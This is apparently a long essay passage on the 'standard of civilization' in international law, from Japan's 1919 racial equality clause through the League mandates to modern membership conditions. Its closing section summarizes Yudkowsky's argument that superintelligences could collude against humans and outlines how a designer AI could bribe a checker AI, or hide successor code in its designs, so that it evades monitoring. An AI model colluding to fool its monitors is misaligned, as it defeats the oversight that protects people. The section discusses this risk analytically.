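Japanese politics also pushed the delegates to persist. *League of Nations and Japan* (2021), an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, describes a widespread fear in the Japanese press that the League would hold back rising nations and preserve the dominance of the victors. About three hundred people, including members of the three main parties, attended a rally against racial discrimination in Tokyo on February 5. Prime Minister Hara Takashi wanted to join the League, and a clause on race would have made joining easier to defend. But he wrote in his diary on March 30 that the issue was not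 big enough to justify withdrawing.

### A permanent seat without the clause

On April 28 Makino told the full conference what had happened to the proposal and said that Japan would keep asking for it. He did not call for a vote because, he and Chinda explained to Tokyo, some states might have voted against their conscience to keep the friendship of Britain and the United States. Japan then signed the Covenant and took a permanent seat on the League's Council, beside Britain, France and Italy. Belgium and Brazil, whose civilization European lawyers did not question, received only temporary seats.

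With that seat, Japan had standing that most European states lacked, in large part because of its army and navy, so the episode cannot show that Japan remained outside international society. Most members supported the principle of racial equality, so the vote does not show that they rejected it as a group. But France and Italy risked little by supporting it, because few Japanese wanted to settle there, and the governments that refused were the ones that expected to have to change their laws.

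Japan did not win equal treatment for its people. Meeting the standard had won respect for its courts and territory, but the standard did not require older members to treat a new member's citizens as they treated Europeans. Of the three explanations of the standard, power best explains Japan's seat on the Council, while race better explains the laws its emigrants faced. In 1922 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Takao Ozawa, who had lived in the country for twenty years, could not become a citizen because he was not white. Two years later Congress barred nearly all immigration from Japan, on the ground that Japanese people could not be naturalized.

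Konoe Fumimaro, a nobleman who had attended the Paris conference as a young man and later became prime minister, wrote in February 1933 that it had been the ideal opportunity to end discrimination by skin color. A month later Japan announced that it was leaving the League. Konoe's complaint was fair, but Japan left because the League refused to accept the state that the Japanese army had set up in Manchuria.

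## How did the League of Nations turn exclusion into guardianship?

The peace settlement let Japan keep the German islands it had occupied north of the equator, but not annex them. Japan governed them as a mandate, under the League's supervision. In October 1931 a Japanese representative therefore took questions from a commission in Geneva about labor, schools, alcohol and the falling number of islanders. Before the war, no standing international body could question a colonial power in this way.

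### Article 22 and the three classes

The victors set out the mandate system in Article 22 of the Covenant. It covered the former German and Ottoman lands whose peoples, in the drafters' view, could not yet stand alone in the "strenuous conditions of the modern world". "Advanced nations" would take charge of their "tutelage" as a sacred trust of civilization. The kind of mandate depended on a people's stage of development and on the territory's location and economy, according to the text in the United Nations' *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*. The victors left out their own colonies, so the League received annual reports on formerly German Tanganyika but none on neighboring British Kenya.

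Diplomats soon called the three kinds of mandate A, B and C.

| Class | Territories | What the governing power could do | Exit in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Iraq, and Palestine with Transjordan (Britain); Syria and Lebanon (France) | Advise and assist nations that the League provisionally recognized as independent | When "able to stand alone" |
| B | Tanganyika (Britain); Ruanda-Urundi (Belgium); Cameroon and Togo (each split between Britain and France) | Govern directly, but suppress the slave trade, build no military bases and give all League members equal trade | None |
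| C | South West Africa (South Africa); New Guinea (Australia); Western Samoa (New Zealand); Nauru (British Empire); islands north of the equator (Japan) | Govern under its own laws, as an "integral" part of its territory, with safeguards for the inhabitants | None |

Lorimer had also used three grades, but he thought Muslim states would never qualify for the highest. Article 22 ranked mostly Muslim populations as the closest to independence. It also required the League to treat the wishes of these class A communities as "a principal consideration" in choosing who would govern them. In the summer of 1919 an American commission toured Syria and found strong opposition to French rule. France still received the mandate, and in July 1920 its troops drove out the Arab government in Damascus.

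The line between B and C had less to do with the inhabitants. The Covenant's reasons for class C included sparse population, small size, remoteness from "the centres of civilization" and closeness to the governing power. These reasons suited South Africa, Australia and New Zealand, which had wanted to annex the territories. Jan Smuts, who published an influential plan for the League in December 1918, had proposed mandates for territories of the fallen European and Ottoman empires, but not for the German colonies in Africa and the Pacific, whose people he considered barbarians who could not govern themselves. Wilson insisted on including the colonies, and class C was the compromise. It carried no promise of equal trade, so Australia could extend its immigration laws to New Guinea, and Japan protested in 1920.

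Oppenheim had written that members of international society treated outsiders at their discretion. Under Article 22 of the League Covenant, a governing power accepted duties, reported on them each year and, for class A mandates, acknowledged that its rule would end. But it owed those duties to the League, and the people under its rule could not sue to enforce them.

### How the Permanent Mandates Commission worked

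Article 22 provided for a permanent commission to examine the annual reports and advise the League's Council. The commission had nine members, later ten, who served as individual experts. Most came from countries that held no mandate, but several were former colonial officials, such as Lord Lugard, who had governed Nigeria for Britain.

The Commission normally met twice a year. After reading a governing power's report, the members questioned the representative it had sent and then drew up observations for the Council. The Permanent Mandates Commission (1924) kept these observations as short as possible and referred readers to the minutes of the meetings, which the League published.

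The representative could reply in writing. In the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931), France's representative defends the subsidies that Togo and Cameroon paid to various institutions, calling them "valuable propaganda" for the territories. New Zealand's representative corrects the Commission's belief that his government had appointed an anthropologist to study Samoan society. He had only meant that Te Rangihiroa, a scholar based in Honolulu, was working somewhere in the Pacific and might have written something useful.

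The Commission could easily make such a mistake because it never visited the territories and could not hear the inhabitants in person. Inhabitants could petition the League, but only through the government they were complaining about, which added its own comments. In 1926 the Commission raised the question of hearing petitioners in person, but the governing powers objected and the Council left the procedure unchanged.

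Between August 1930 and April 1931, Kurdish chiefs and notables in Iraq sent eight petitions. Some demanded a Kurdish state, while others complained of violence during elections in the town of Sulaimaniya. William Rappard, the Commission's Swiss member, reported on the petitions in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931). He ruled the demands for a separate state inadmissible because neither the Covenant nor Britain's treaties with Iraq provided for one. He wrote that the Commission could not investigate the violence and was therefore "bound to accept the reassuring statements" of Britain. He added that he had never felt the weakness of the procedure "more keenly". He also thought the Kurds' discontent was real and feared it would spread once Britain left.

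The Commission was just as cautious about Western Samoa. In December 1929 New Zealand police fired on a march by the Mau, a Samoan movement that opposed New Zealand's administration, and killed at least eight people, including the high chief Tupua Tamasese. In 1930 an exiled merchant, a clergyman and a women's peace organization each submitted a petition. The Commission regretted that New Zealand's representative had not given it fuller information, but it took no action and would not give an opinion on cases that New Zealand's courts had already heard.

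Even the Commission's meetings depended on the governments it supervised, which sat in the Assembly that voted its budget. For 1932 the Assembly paid for only one session. The Commission warned that it would be "absolutely unable" to do its job if this continued.

### Whether publicity restrained the governing powers

The Commission could not impose penalties, so it had to rely on publicity. The League of Nations claimed that the governing powers, under "the searchlight of public opinion", had generally applied the principles of the mandates.

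The record on violence does not support this. In October 1925 French forces shelled Damascus during a revolt and killed many hundreds of people. The Commission held a special session in Rome early in 1926 and criticized France's administration. That May, French forces shelled the city again. The Commission had been at work for eight years when the police in Samoa fired on the marchers.

The historian Susan Pedersen makes a different case for publicity in her 2015 book on the system. According to *The Guardians*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, she argues that oversight made "imperial governance more burdensome" and helped to establish statehood as the norm. Officials had to collect statistics, prepare answers and defend in public what they had once settled privately, so governments began to ask whether direct rule was worth the trouble. In *Booked*, an interview with Pedersen,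 Shenk says the League's bureaucrats "helped to destroy the imperial order they had set out to protect". On this account, supervision could hasten the end of formal rule without making the rulers any gentler. It is hard to separate the effects of scrutiny from those of revolts and the Depression, but Britain's conduct in Iraq fits Pedersen's account well.

### The conditions for ending a mandate

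Britain never ruled Iraq quite as Article 22 set out. After a revolt in 1920, it installed Faisal as king and governed through treaties with him. In November 1929 it announced that it would recommend Iraq for League membership in 1932. At a meeting reported by the League of Nations (1929), the Commission's chairman described the proposal in terms of family law, saying that Britain wanted its "ward" to "be declared of age" and that the Commission had to find out whether the ward could manage its own affairs.

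The League had not decided what a country needed before its mandate could end. The Permanent Mandates Commission drew up general conditions in June 1931, and the Council adopted them on September 4. A country had to have the institutions of a modern state and the "social conditions and civic spirit" to make them work. Oppenheim had similarly required that a state's subjects, as well as its government, understand international law. The Commission also named five specific conditions, and that autumn it reported on whether Iraq met them.

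| Condition | Finding on Iraq |
|---|---|
| A settled government that can keep essential services running | Met, on Britain's word |
| Able to maintain its territory and independence | Unable to repel a foreign army alone, but met if Iraq joined the League and its alliance with Britain took effect |
| Able to keep the peace throughout its territory | Met, on Britain's word |
| Enough money for normal government | Finances sound; no opinion on a system whose currency was not yet in circulation |
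| Laws and courts that give equal and regular justice to all | Met, subject to improvements and to guarantees at least equal to those in a 1931 agreement with Britain |

The Council had promised "a searching investigation" of each case, but the Commission admitted that it had been unable to observe anything in Iraq first-hand. It relied on Britain's reports and answers, and on petitions with Britain's comments on them.

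Britain's special report on Iraq's progress argued that the country did not need an "ideal standard of administrative efficiency" or have to bear comparison with the "most highly developed and civilised nations". The Commission found this reasonable. Britain also told the Commission in June 1931 that if Iraq proved unworthy, "the moral responsibility" would be Britain's. The Commission wrote that without this declaration it could not have contemplated ending the mandate.

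Britain had its own reasons to vouch for Iraq. The Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*, the announcement of a talk by Pedersen, explains that Britain's agreement with nationalist elites let it keep crucial economic concessions and military rights and escape "further irritating international scrutiny". Under a treaty of alliance signed in June 1930, Britain kept air bases near Basra and west of the Euphrates for 25 years. Iraq promised to consult Britain on foreign policy and, in wartime, to open its railways, rivers and ports to British forces. The Iraq Petroleum Company, in which British firms had a large share, kept its oil concession.

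The treaty also helped Iraq pass. Iraq could not defend itself, so the Commission counted Britain's promise to defend it as evidence that Iraq was ready for independence from Britain. The Commission's finding on public order was just as generous, since British aircraft had helped the Iraqi army fight a Kurdish rising the previous winter.

China had faced a much stricter examination in 1926, when a commission of foreign governments refused to give up their consular courts. The main difference from Iraq's case was that these governments would have lost privileges by reporting favorably on China, while Britain had secured what it wanted in Iraq beforehand.

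### The old requirements in new form

The Commission kept most of Gong's requirements but dropped the one on family customs, so polygamy was no obstacle for Iraq. Unlike China in 1880, Iraq had a text it could cite and a specific body it could address.

The Commission also listed seven guarantees that a new state had to give. It had to protect minorities, respect freedom of conscience and the work of missionaries, and honor debts, legal rights and treaties that dated from the mandate. Two of the seven concerned the treatment of foreigners in court. In the Near East, the old capitulations would return unless the League's Council approved another arrangement. Iraq avoided them by promising in May 1932 to keep British judges in its courts for ten years. Turkey had refused a similar demand at Lausanne, but it was in a stronger position because it had just won a war.

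The clause on minorities was the largest addition to the older requirements. Iraq agreed not to alter the main provisions without the consent of a majority of the Council. Any Council member could report a breach and take Iraq to the world court in a legal dispute.

Countries that applied for League membership in the ordinary way faced a shorter test. Article 1 of the Covenant, reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, required a candidate to be "fully self-governing", to guarantee that it would keep its obligations, and to win the agreement of two-thirds of the Assembly. Founding members were exempt from these conditions, including India, which had belonged since January 1920 although Britain governed it.

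### Iraq after 1932

The Assembly admitted Iraq on October 3, 1932, and the mandate ended. Within a year Iraq faced the first serious test of its promises. The Assyrians were a Christian minority, many of whom had fled Turkey during the First World War, and Britain had recruited some of them as soldiers. In August 1933 Iraqi troops killed hundreds of Assyrians around the northern village of Simele. The British estimated about 600 deaths, and Assyrians estimated thousands.

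The League's Council took up the case that October. Iraq's delegate admitted excesses, and the Council set up a committee to find the Assyrians a home in another country. Plans for Brazil and British Guiana failed, and several thousand Assyrians eventually settled in Syria, which was still under French mandate. Nobody took Iraq to the world court, and Iraq kept its seat in the League. Britain's moral responsibility had no legal consequences. The other members treated Iraq much as they had treated one another after massacres and broken promises.

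History Today's *Creating Iraq's Military State* connects the army's later role to the terms of independence. Britain kept its bases, foreign forces acted with impunity, and the Iraqi army became a means of internal repression. In 1936 a general overthrew the cabinet. Another coup in 1941 brought in a government that Britain regarded as friendly to Germany. British forces then fought the Iraqi army, took Baghdad and restored their allies to power. The Commission had accepted the British alliance as Iraq's protection against aggressors without considering how Iraq would be protected from Britain.

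### South West Africa

No class C territory came close to such an examination. South Africa had conquered South West Africa from Germany in 1915. Most of the territory's Herero and Nama had died in a German campaign of extermination between 1904 and 1908, which the victors cited against Germany in 1919.

In 1922, the second year of South Africa's mandate over South West Africa, the Bondelswarts, a Nama community in the south, resisted South African officials after a dispute partly over a heavy dog tax. South Africa sent troops and aircraft, which killed about a hundred people. The League's Permanent Mandates Commission criticized the administration, but its members could not agree on a full verdict. The League Council closed the matter by expressing hope that the community's conditions would improve.

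The Rehoboth community, descendants of Dutch-speaking settlers and African women, petitioned about a 1923 proclamation on how South Africa would govern them. When they wrote again in January 1931, they said they did not understand the Commission's answer to their last petition. The Commission asked South Africa to have the answer explained to them and repeated its advice that they discuss the matter with the administrator and learn to work with him.

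After the League dissolved in 1946, the United Nations replaced the mandates with a trusteeship system. South Africa asked to annex South West Africa instead. The General Assembly refused, and South Africa declined to put the territory under trusteeship. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the mandate still bound South Africa.

Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa in November 1960, arguing that apartheid in South West Africa violated the sacred trust. A few weeks later, the UN General Assembly declared that a lack of preparation must never be a pretext for delaying independence. The two countries could sue because they had been League members, and the mandate let members, but not the territory's inhabitants, bring disputes to the world court. In 1966 the judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided that the two countries had no legal interest of their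 own in how South Africa treated the territory's people. By that reasoning, neither the inhabitants nor an individual member could enforce the trust in court. The General Assembly ended the mandate later that year, and in 1971 the court advised that South Africa had to leave. The territory became independent as Namibia in 1990, after more than two decades of guerrilla war.

### A path to statehood or continued control

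Linklater (2013), in *Civilizations and International Society*, sees the change as giving the colonies hope of membership, provided that they first modernized on the Western model.

Anghie's reading is harsher. As Chiam summarizes it, the mandate system claimed to transfer sovereignty but kept the new states subordinate by other means. Nineteenth-century lawyers had asked whether a community had a territory, a population and a government. The League turned each of these into a "project", so statehood came to depend on economic development, death rates and the reform of native institutions. Anghie also argues that lawyers replaced the openly racial contrast between civilized and uncivilized peoples with an economic one between "advanced" and "backward".

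The Commission's daily work supports his account. At its 1931 autumn session it reviewed the removal of chiefs in Ruanda-Urundi, agricultural credit in Togo and population statistics in one territory after another. But the conditions for release do not mention death rates or economic growth, and the Commission accepted that Iraq could be released while still well short of the ideal. His account therefore describes the League's supervision of its wards better than its release of them.

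Most of the evidence on control favors Anghie. Of fourteen mandates, only Iraq became independent under League supervision, and Britain kept its bases there. France signed a similar treaty with Syria in 1936, but its parliament never ratified it. Pedersen's work suggests that Britain accepted Iraqi independence because it could keep what it valued there more easily through a treaty than through a mandate it had to defend in Geneva every year, a motive that Anghie's account leaves less room for.

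The promise still gave people in class A territories an argument that the older test had denied them. In December 1930 the Arab Executive Committee in Palestine cited Article 22 against the British mandate, which included a commitment to a Jewish national home. The committee demanded an elected council and a government responsible to that council. The Commission's rapporteur, Leopoldo Palacios of Spain, acknowledged "the force of some of the petitioners' arguments". But he classed the demand to abolish the mandate as incompatible with the mandate's terms, and advised his colleagues that it was unnecessary to examine the petition separately.

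## Did the standard survive decolonization?

The founders of the United Nations did not mention civilization in the entry test they wrote in 1945. Article 2 of the Charter bases the organization on the "sovereign equality" of its members. Article 4 opens membership to any "peace-loving" state that accepts the Charter's obligations and is "able and willing" to carry them out. Lorimer had also asked for will and power, but Article 4 contains nothing about religion, courts or family customs.

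Existing members still voted on each application, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto it. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union offered to admit Italy and Finland if the others accepted Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a member could bargain in this way. In 1948 the judges advised, by nine votes to six, that no member could make its consent depend on conditions outside Article 4. Oppenheim's theory had placed no such limit on members. The opinion did not end the deadlock, which lasted until the two sides agreed to admit sixteen states together in 1955.

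In Chapter XI of the UN Charter, the governments that ruled colonies accepted a "sacred trust", the League of Nations' phrase for its mandates, and promised to develop self-government according to each people's "varying stages of advancement". The chapter set no dates, so in 1945 a colonial power could still lawfully say that its subjects were not ready.

### Resolution 1514

On December 14, 1960, the UN General Assembly rejected the argument that a people had to be prepared for self-government before becoming independent. Resolution 1514, sponsored by 43 African and Asian states, declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It called on colonial powers to transfer authority without conditions and without distinction of race, creed or color. The vote was 89 to 0, with nine abstentions, including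 Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal, South Africa and the United States.

The delegates voted during a crisis that seemed to support delaying independence until colonies were prepared for it. When Belgium left the Congo on June 30, 1960, the country had fewer than thirty Congolese university graduates. The army mutinied within days, Belgian troops returned, and the province of Katanga seceded. But Belgium had kept Congolese people out of higher education for most of its rule, so the case also showed why a ruler should not be allowed to use its subjects' lack of preparation as a reason to delay independence.

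Resolution 1514 protected the territorial integrity of each country, so minorities and indigenous peoples inside a colony gained no right to their own state. The next day, in Resolution 1541, the Assembly kept one test of readiness: a territory that wanted to merge with an existing state should first reach "an advanced stage of self-government". General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, but in 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Resolution 1514 had stated a rule of customary law, and that Britain had therefore acted unlawfully when it detached the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965.

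### War, independence movements and new norms

The Second World War weakened the old test. Japan captured Singapore in 1942 and overran most of Europe's colonies in Southeast Asia, and Germany, which lawyers had always counted as civilized, murdered six million Jews. But the victors did not conclude that their own empires should end. French forces killed thousands of Algerians around Sétif in the weeks after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Netherlands fought to keep Indonesia until 1949.

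Independence movements did more than the new norm to end colonial rule. They made it expensive in India, Indonesia, Vietnam and Algeria, and the governments they formed supplied votes at the United Nations. Seventeen new members, nearly all of them African, joined in 1960 before the Assembly adopted Resolution 1514. The new norm therefore came too late to have caused most of the largest changes.

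Pressure in the UN General Assembly explains the later and smaller cases better than force does. Nauru became independent in 1968 with about 6,000 people, and Tuvalu in 1978 with about 8,000. Neither fought a war or had the means to defend itself, and Lawrence had thought places of that size too small to be states. But by then, a government that kept such a territory against its people's wishes had to justify itself to an Assembly full of former colonies.

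The norm could also keep a government out. In November 1965 the leaders of Rhodesia's white minority, about 5 percent of the population, declared independence from Britain. The Security Council called on all states not to recognize what it termed an "illegal racist minority régime", and none did, although the regime controlled the territory for fourteen years. The Council judged the settler government by its treatment of Africans, reversing the nineteenth-century European practice of judging African governments by their treatment of white settlers.

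### "Civilized nations" in Article 38

The statute of the International Court of Justice still uses the old vocabulary. Article 38 directs the judges to apply treaties, custom, and "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations". Judge Fouad Ammoun of Lebanon attacked the reference to "civilized nations" in a 1969 opinion as a legacy of colonialism. Article 9 refers to civilization in a plural sense, asking governments to elect judges who together represent "the main forms of civilization".

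The International Law Commission, a body of experts that the General Assembly elects to codify international law, has dropped the phrase "civilized nations" from its account of general principles of law. Its *General principles of law* (2025) instead requires that "the community of nations" recognize a principle. Oyarzábal (2025), in *General principles of law*, told the Commission that the new wording comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and removes an "anachronistic" term. The drafters also considered "international community", "community of States" and a reference to the world's principal legal systems.

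Governments argued about what should replace "civilized nations" rather than whether to remove it. According to a United Nations report of a 2021 debate, the American representative found "community of nations" ambiguous and preferred "recognized by States". The difference matters because, as Oyarzábal noted, the Commission wanted to let international organizations contribute to recognition. Non-governmental organizations can supply context, but their views do not count as recognition.

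The Commission finished its work on July 27, 2026, and sent the conclusions to the General Assembly. Weinem (2026), in *Can International Law Form Its Own General Principles?*, reports that states objected to a different part of the text, which allows principles to form within international law as well as in national legal systems.

The phrase "civilized nations" remains in force because the Commission cannot change Article 38, which can be amended only by the procedure for amending the Charter, including ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. But if judges follow the Commission's new text, they would need to compare national legal systems as widely and representatively as possible to find a principle common to them, whereas Westlake had required only a general consensus of opinion within European civilization.

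### Four sets of conditions

After the Cold War, European governments again had to decide which new states to recognize. On December 16, 1991, as Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union broke up, the foreign ministers of the European Community agreed on guidelines. A new state had to:

- respect the UN Charter and the main European agreements on democracy, the rule of law and human rights;
- guarantee the rights of ethnic and national groups and minorities;
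- accept that frontiers could change only peacefully and by agreement;
- accept existing commitments on disarmament and nuclear non-proliferation;
- settle questions of state succession and regional disputes by agreement, using arbitration where appropriate.

The European Community asked a panel of constitutional judges, chaired by Robert Badinter of France, to assess the Yugoslav republics. The panel had already advised that a state exists as a matter of fact and that recognition is purely declaratory. In January 1992 it found that Slovenia and Macedonia met the conditions for recognition and that Croatia's law on minorities still fell short. Germany had announced its recognition of Croatia before the panel reported, and the rest of the Community followed on January 15. Macedonia had to wait because Greece objected to its name, and it joined the United Nations in 1993 under a provisional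 one.

The Community thus had a published text and a panel of judges, which nineteenth-century candidates had lacked, but its members overrode the panel both to grant recognition and to withhold it. Members also did not always hold themselves to the same requirements. France required candidates to protect minorities while maintaining that it had none of its own.

In June 1993 the leaders of the European Community's member states, which were about to form the European Union, set the Copenhagen criteria for joining it. A candidate needed stable institutions that guaranteed democracy, the rule of law, human rights and protection of minorities. It needed a market economy that could withstand competition within the Union, and the ability to take on the obligations of membership. The leaders added that they would also consider the Union's capacity to absorb new members, which candidates could not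 control.

Eight formerly communist states had met the European Union's conditions for membership by 2004. Turkey applied in 1987 and began negotiations in 2005, but the talks had stalled by 2018. Members that fall short after joining face much milder consequences. The Union's treaty allows the others to suspend a member's voting rights only after they agree unanimously that it has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values. The European Parliament began that procedure against Hungary in 2018, but by the end of 2025 no member had lost its voting rights. Withholding money was easier, and in December 2022 the Union froze about €6.3 billion in funds meant for Hungary.

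The United Nations had administered Kosovo since NATO's war against Yugoslavia in 1999. In 2002 the head of its mission, Michael Steiner, announced a policy called "standards before status", under which Kosovo had to meet eight standards before any talks on whether it would become independent. The standards required working democratic institutions, the rule of law, freedom of movement, the return of refugees and rights for minorities, a sound economy, property rights, dialogue with Belgrade, and limits on the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency force made up largely of former guerrillas.

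The UN's policy in Kosovo resembled the League's conditions for ending a mandate, but the list was longer. In March 2004, riots by mostly Albanian crowds left nineteen people dead and drove about 4,000, mainly Serbs, from their homes. A UN envoy, Kai Eide, reported in 2005 that progress on the standards was uneven, but he recommended starting talks on Kosovo's status anyway because delay had become dangerous. The people of Kosovo could not vote the mission out, and its officials and the NATO-led troops were largely immune from the local courts whose independence the mission was assessing. Kosovo declared independence in 2008. About a hundred governments have recognized it, but Russia's opposition has kept it out of the United Nations.

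From 1980 the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund lent to indebted governments that agreed to cut spending, sell state companies and open their markets, a policy called structural adjustment. In 1989 the Bank blamed Africa's economic troubles partly on a "crisis of governance", and lenders increasingly set conditions on courts, budgets and corruption. Donors pressed Malawi to reduce its fertilizer subsidies while the United States and European governments heavily subsidized their own farmers.

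The European Union also attaches terms to trade. Under its scheme for vulnerable developing countries, it can remove most tariffs on a country's exports if the government ratifies and carries out 27 international conventions on human rights, labor, the environment and governance. Sri Lanka lost this preference in 2010, after the European Commission found that the country had not carried out three human rights treaties, and regained it in 2017.

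### Human rights as a new standard

The American political scientist Jack Donnelly accepted the comparison between human rights and the old standard, and defended human rights as a test for membership. In a 1998 article, "Human Rights: A New Standard of Civilization?", he argued that Europeans had discredited the language of civilization by abusing it, but that one sound idea behind it was that full membership in international society should depend partly on just and humane conduct. The old standard had mainly protected foreigners, and he thought human rights expressed this idea better because they belong to every person and limit every government, including those of the West.

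The history of the human rights treaties supports him more than his critics tend to admit. In 1950, when the General Assembly debated whether a human rights treaty should apply automatically in colonies, Belgium's delegate objected that such rules presupposed a high degree of civilization. Newly independent states voted for automatic application. African and Asian governments also pressed for the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, which the Assembly adopted a year before its two general covenants on human rights. The convention went much further than the racial equality clause Japan had sought in 1919, although it still let states distinguish between citizens and foreigners.

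The Kenyan-American lawyer Makau Mutua argued in a 2001 article that human rights advocates tell a story about savages, victims and saviors, in which the savages and victims are usually non-Western and the saviors are Western. He was replying to the whole human rights movement rather than to Donnelly in particular. *The Return of the Standard of Civilization* (Fidler, 2001) quotes the legal scholar Benedict Kingsbury, who criticized liberal lawyers for dividing the world into zones. In their division, states in the liberal zone practiced "a higher degree of legal civilization" and let others in when they met the requirements.

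These critics' best evidence is how the rules are enforced. The International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002, tries individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States, Russia and China have not joined, but as permanent members of the UN Security Council they can help refer cases in other non-member states to the Court, as the Council did with Sudan in 2005 and Libya in 2011. Under the Sudan referral, personnel from other non-member states who served on authorized missions answered only to their own countries' courts, much as Westerners in nineteenth-century China answered to their own consuls. This is an argument against how powerful states apply the rules, though, and victims in Darfur had no obvious reason to want the rules gone.

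### Fidler on economic reform

Fidler, an American international lawyer, made a broader claim than Donnelly. He argued that international law was again spreading Western values to other societies, this time through human rights but also through trade agreements, investment treaties, structural adjustment and demands for good governance. He had earlier asked whether structural adjustment was a "kinder, gentler" system of capitulations.

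He compared the two standards. Consular courts had protected Western merchants' property, while modern trade and investment law requires changes that affect every business in the country. The old demand for an organized bureaucracy became a demand for good governance and measures against corruption. The demand for Western-style courts became a demand for the rule of law, and democracy was added. He concluded that the new standard was more intrusive, because the old one had not required countries to adopt any particular form of government or treat their own people equally.

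Fidler did not think greed alone explained this. In his view, states need some shared standard to deal with one another because they have no common government and their cultures differ, and the strongest states define it. He took from Edmund Burke the idea that similar laws and customs bind nations more firmly than treaties do. But Burke also thought that if Britain could not govern India well without harming itself, the two should separate rather than sacrifice India's people. Fidler saw Burke as a possible critic of the new standard, but noted that Burke had never explained how the two countries could trade without some common rules.

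The parallels are real, but Fidler's table groups very different kinds of pressure. A government that signs a trade agreement takes part in the negotiations and can usually withdraw, whereas Britain obtained its courts in China by war. Fidler also wrote at the height of Western power and saw no rival to liberalism with universal appeal. China has since become a major lender to developing countries, usually without demanding democratic reform, so many governments now have a choice of creditors.

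### Telling a fair condition from the old kind

Fidler challenged anyone who rejected his thesis to explain how the new standard differs from the nineteenth-century one. The two standards differ most in who judged the candidates, whether the judges met the same test, and what a government lost by refusing.

| Condition | Who set and judged it | Did it bind existing members? | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
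| Legal reform in China, 1902 | Britain, whose subjects held the privilege | No | Foreign courts stayed |
| Recognition guidelines, 1991 | European Community governments, advised by judges | Partly | No recognition, possibly during a war |
| Copenhagen criteria, 1993 | Member governments | Yes, with weak enforcement | No membership; statehood intact |
| Standards for Kosovo, 2002 | The UN mission that governed it | No | No talks on independence |
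| Structural adjustment | Lenders in which rich states held most votes | Only if they borrowed | No loan, often in a debt crisis |
| EU trade preferences | The European Union | Largely | Higher tariffs |

The consequences of refusal matter most, because they determine whether a candidate's agreement means anything. Norwegian voters rejected joining the European Community in 1972 and the European Union in 1994, and Norway kept its territory, courts and treaties. The Union can reasonably ask a good deal of candidates, since members share a budget and a court. It is weakest in its treatment of existing members, because a test applied only before entry rewards governments for reforming only until they join.

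Recognition is harder to defend as a club's choice of members, since a state has no other international society to join. A condition on recognition is fairer when it protects people the new government could harm, as the clauses on minorities did, and when a neutral body decides whether the government has met it. Bosnia shows the limits of even a good condition. The Badinter panel wanted evidence that Bosnia's people supported independence, so the government held a referendum, which most Bosnian Serbs boycotted. The European Community recognized Bosnia in April 1992, at the start of a war that killed about 100,000 people.

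Kosovo comes closest to the nineteenth-century standard. One body wrote the standards, governed the territory and judged the results, and failure meant remaining under that body's government. Loan conditions are an intermediate case. A finance minister can refuse them in principle, but one who cannot pay for next month's fuel imports is in much the same position as the governments that signed unequal treaties, although the lender did not cause the shortage by military force.

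### "Civilization" in 2025 and 2026

Anderson begins his essay on the standard with two French historians. Lucien Febvre traced how writers went from treating "civilization" as a single ideal to describing many civilizations, and Fernand Braudel believed that the singular no longer mattered much. Scholars now mostly use the singular to criticize it, as Zheng did in replying to Anderson in 2025, while governments use both the singular and the plural.

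The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 warned that Europe faced "civilizational erasure", partly because of migration, and said Washington wanted Europe to remain European. It also said the administration did not want to impose democratic or other social change on countries whose traditions differed widely. This was nearly the reverse of what Fidler described in 2001, because the leading Western power was giving up the demand that others become liberal and was judging its own allies by whether they stayed Western. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Europeans that they and Americans belonged to one Western civilization. He also listed anti-colonial uprisings among the causes of the West's decline after 1945.

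China's government speaks of civilizations in the plural. In 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global Civilization Initiative, which calls on countries to treat civilizations as equal and not to impose their own values or models on others. At China's proposal, the UN General Assembly created an International Day for Dialogue among Civilizations, first observed on June 10, 2025. The idea has obvious appeal for countries that European lawyers once called half-civilized. It also helps a government dismiss foreign complaints about its prisons, because the government can present obligations it accepted by treaty as other countries' values.

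## Could superintelligent systems make a pact that humans cannot join?

People have both set and taken every test for membership, from the Ottoman Empire's to Kosovo's. A government that failed could study those who had judged it, hire their lawyers and apply again. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, described a group that humans could not join by any such effort. Its members would be superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any person, and they would trust one another because each could work out from the others' code what they would do.

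### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky made the argument in "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. The list is on the website of MIRI, the Californian research institute he co-founded. He first argues that developers do not know how to make such a system care about people. In points 34 and 35 he responds to the common hope that, if there are many systems with different goals, people can play them off against one another.

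In point 34 he imagines 20 superintelligences, each with its own goals, sharing a world with humanity. He thinks the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is that the 20 cooperate with each other "but not with humanity". An equilibrium is a situation in which no party gains by changing its own behavior alone. One reason humans would be left out, he says, is that they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

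In point 35 he applies this to safety plans in which one AI checks another's work. Suppose an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the designs of an AI that secretly wants staples. The people in charge hope that the checker will report a dangerous design, because it gains nothing from staples. But even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. The offer works only if the checker can verify that the designer will keep its word, which Yudkowsky says "excludes human-level intelligences".

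He also gives a version for readers who doubt that a commitment alone can bind anyone. The designer hides in its design the code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two of them. A superhuman checker can see this, but a human cannot.

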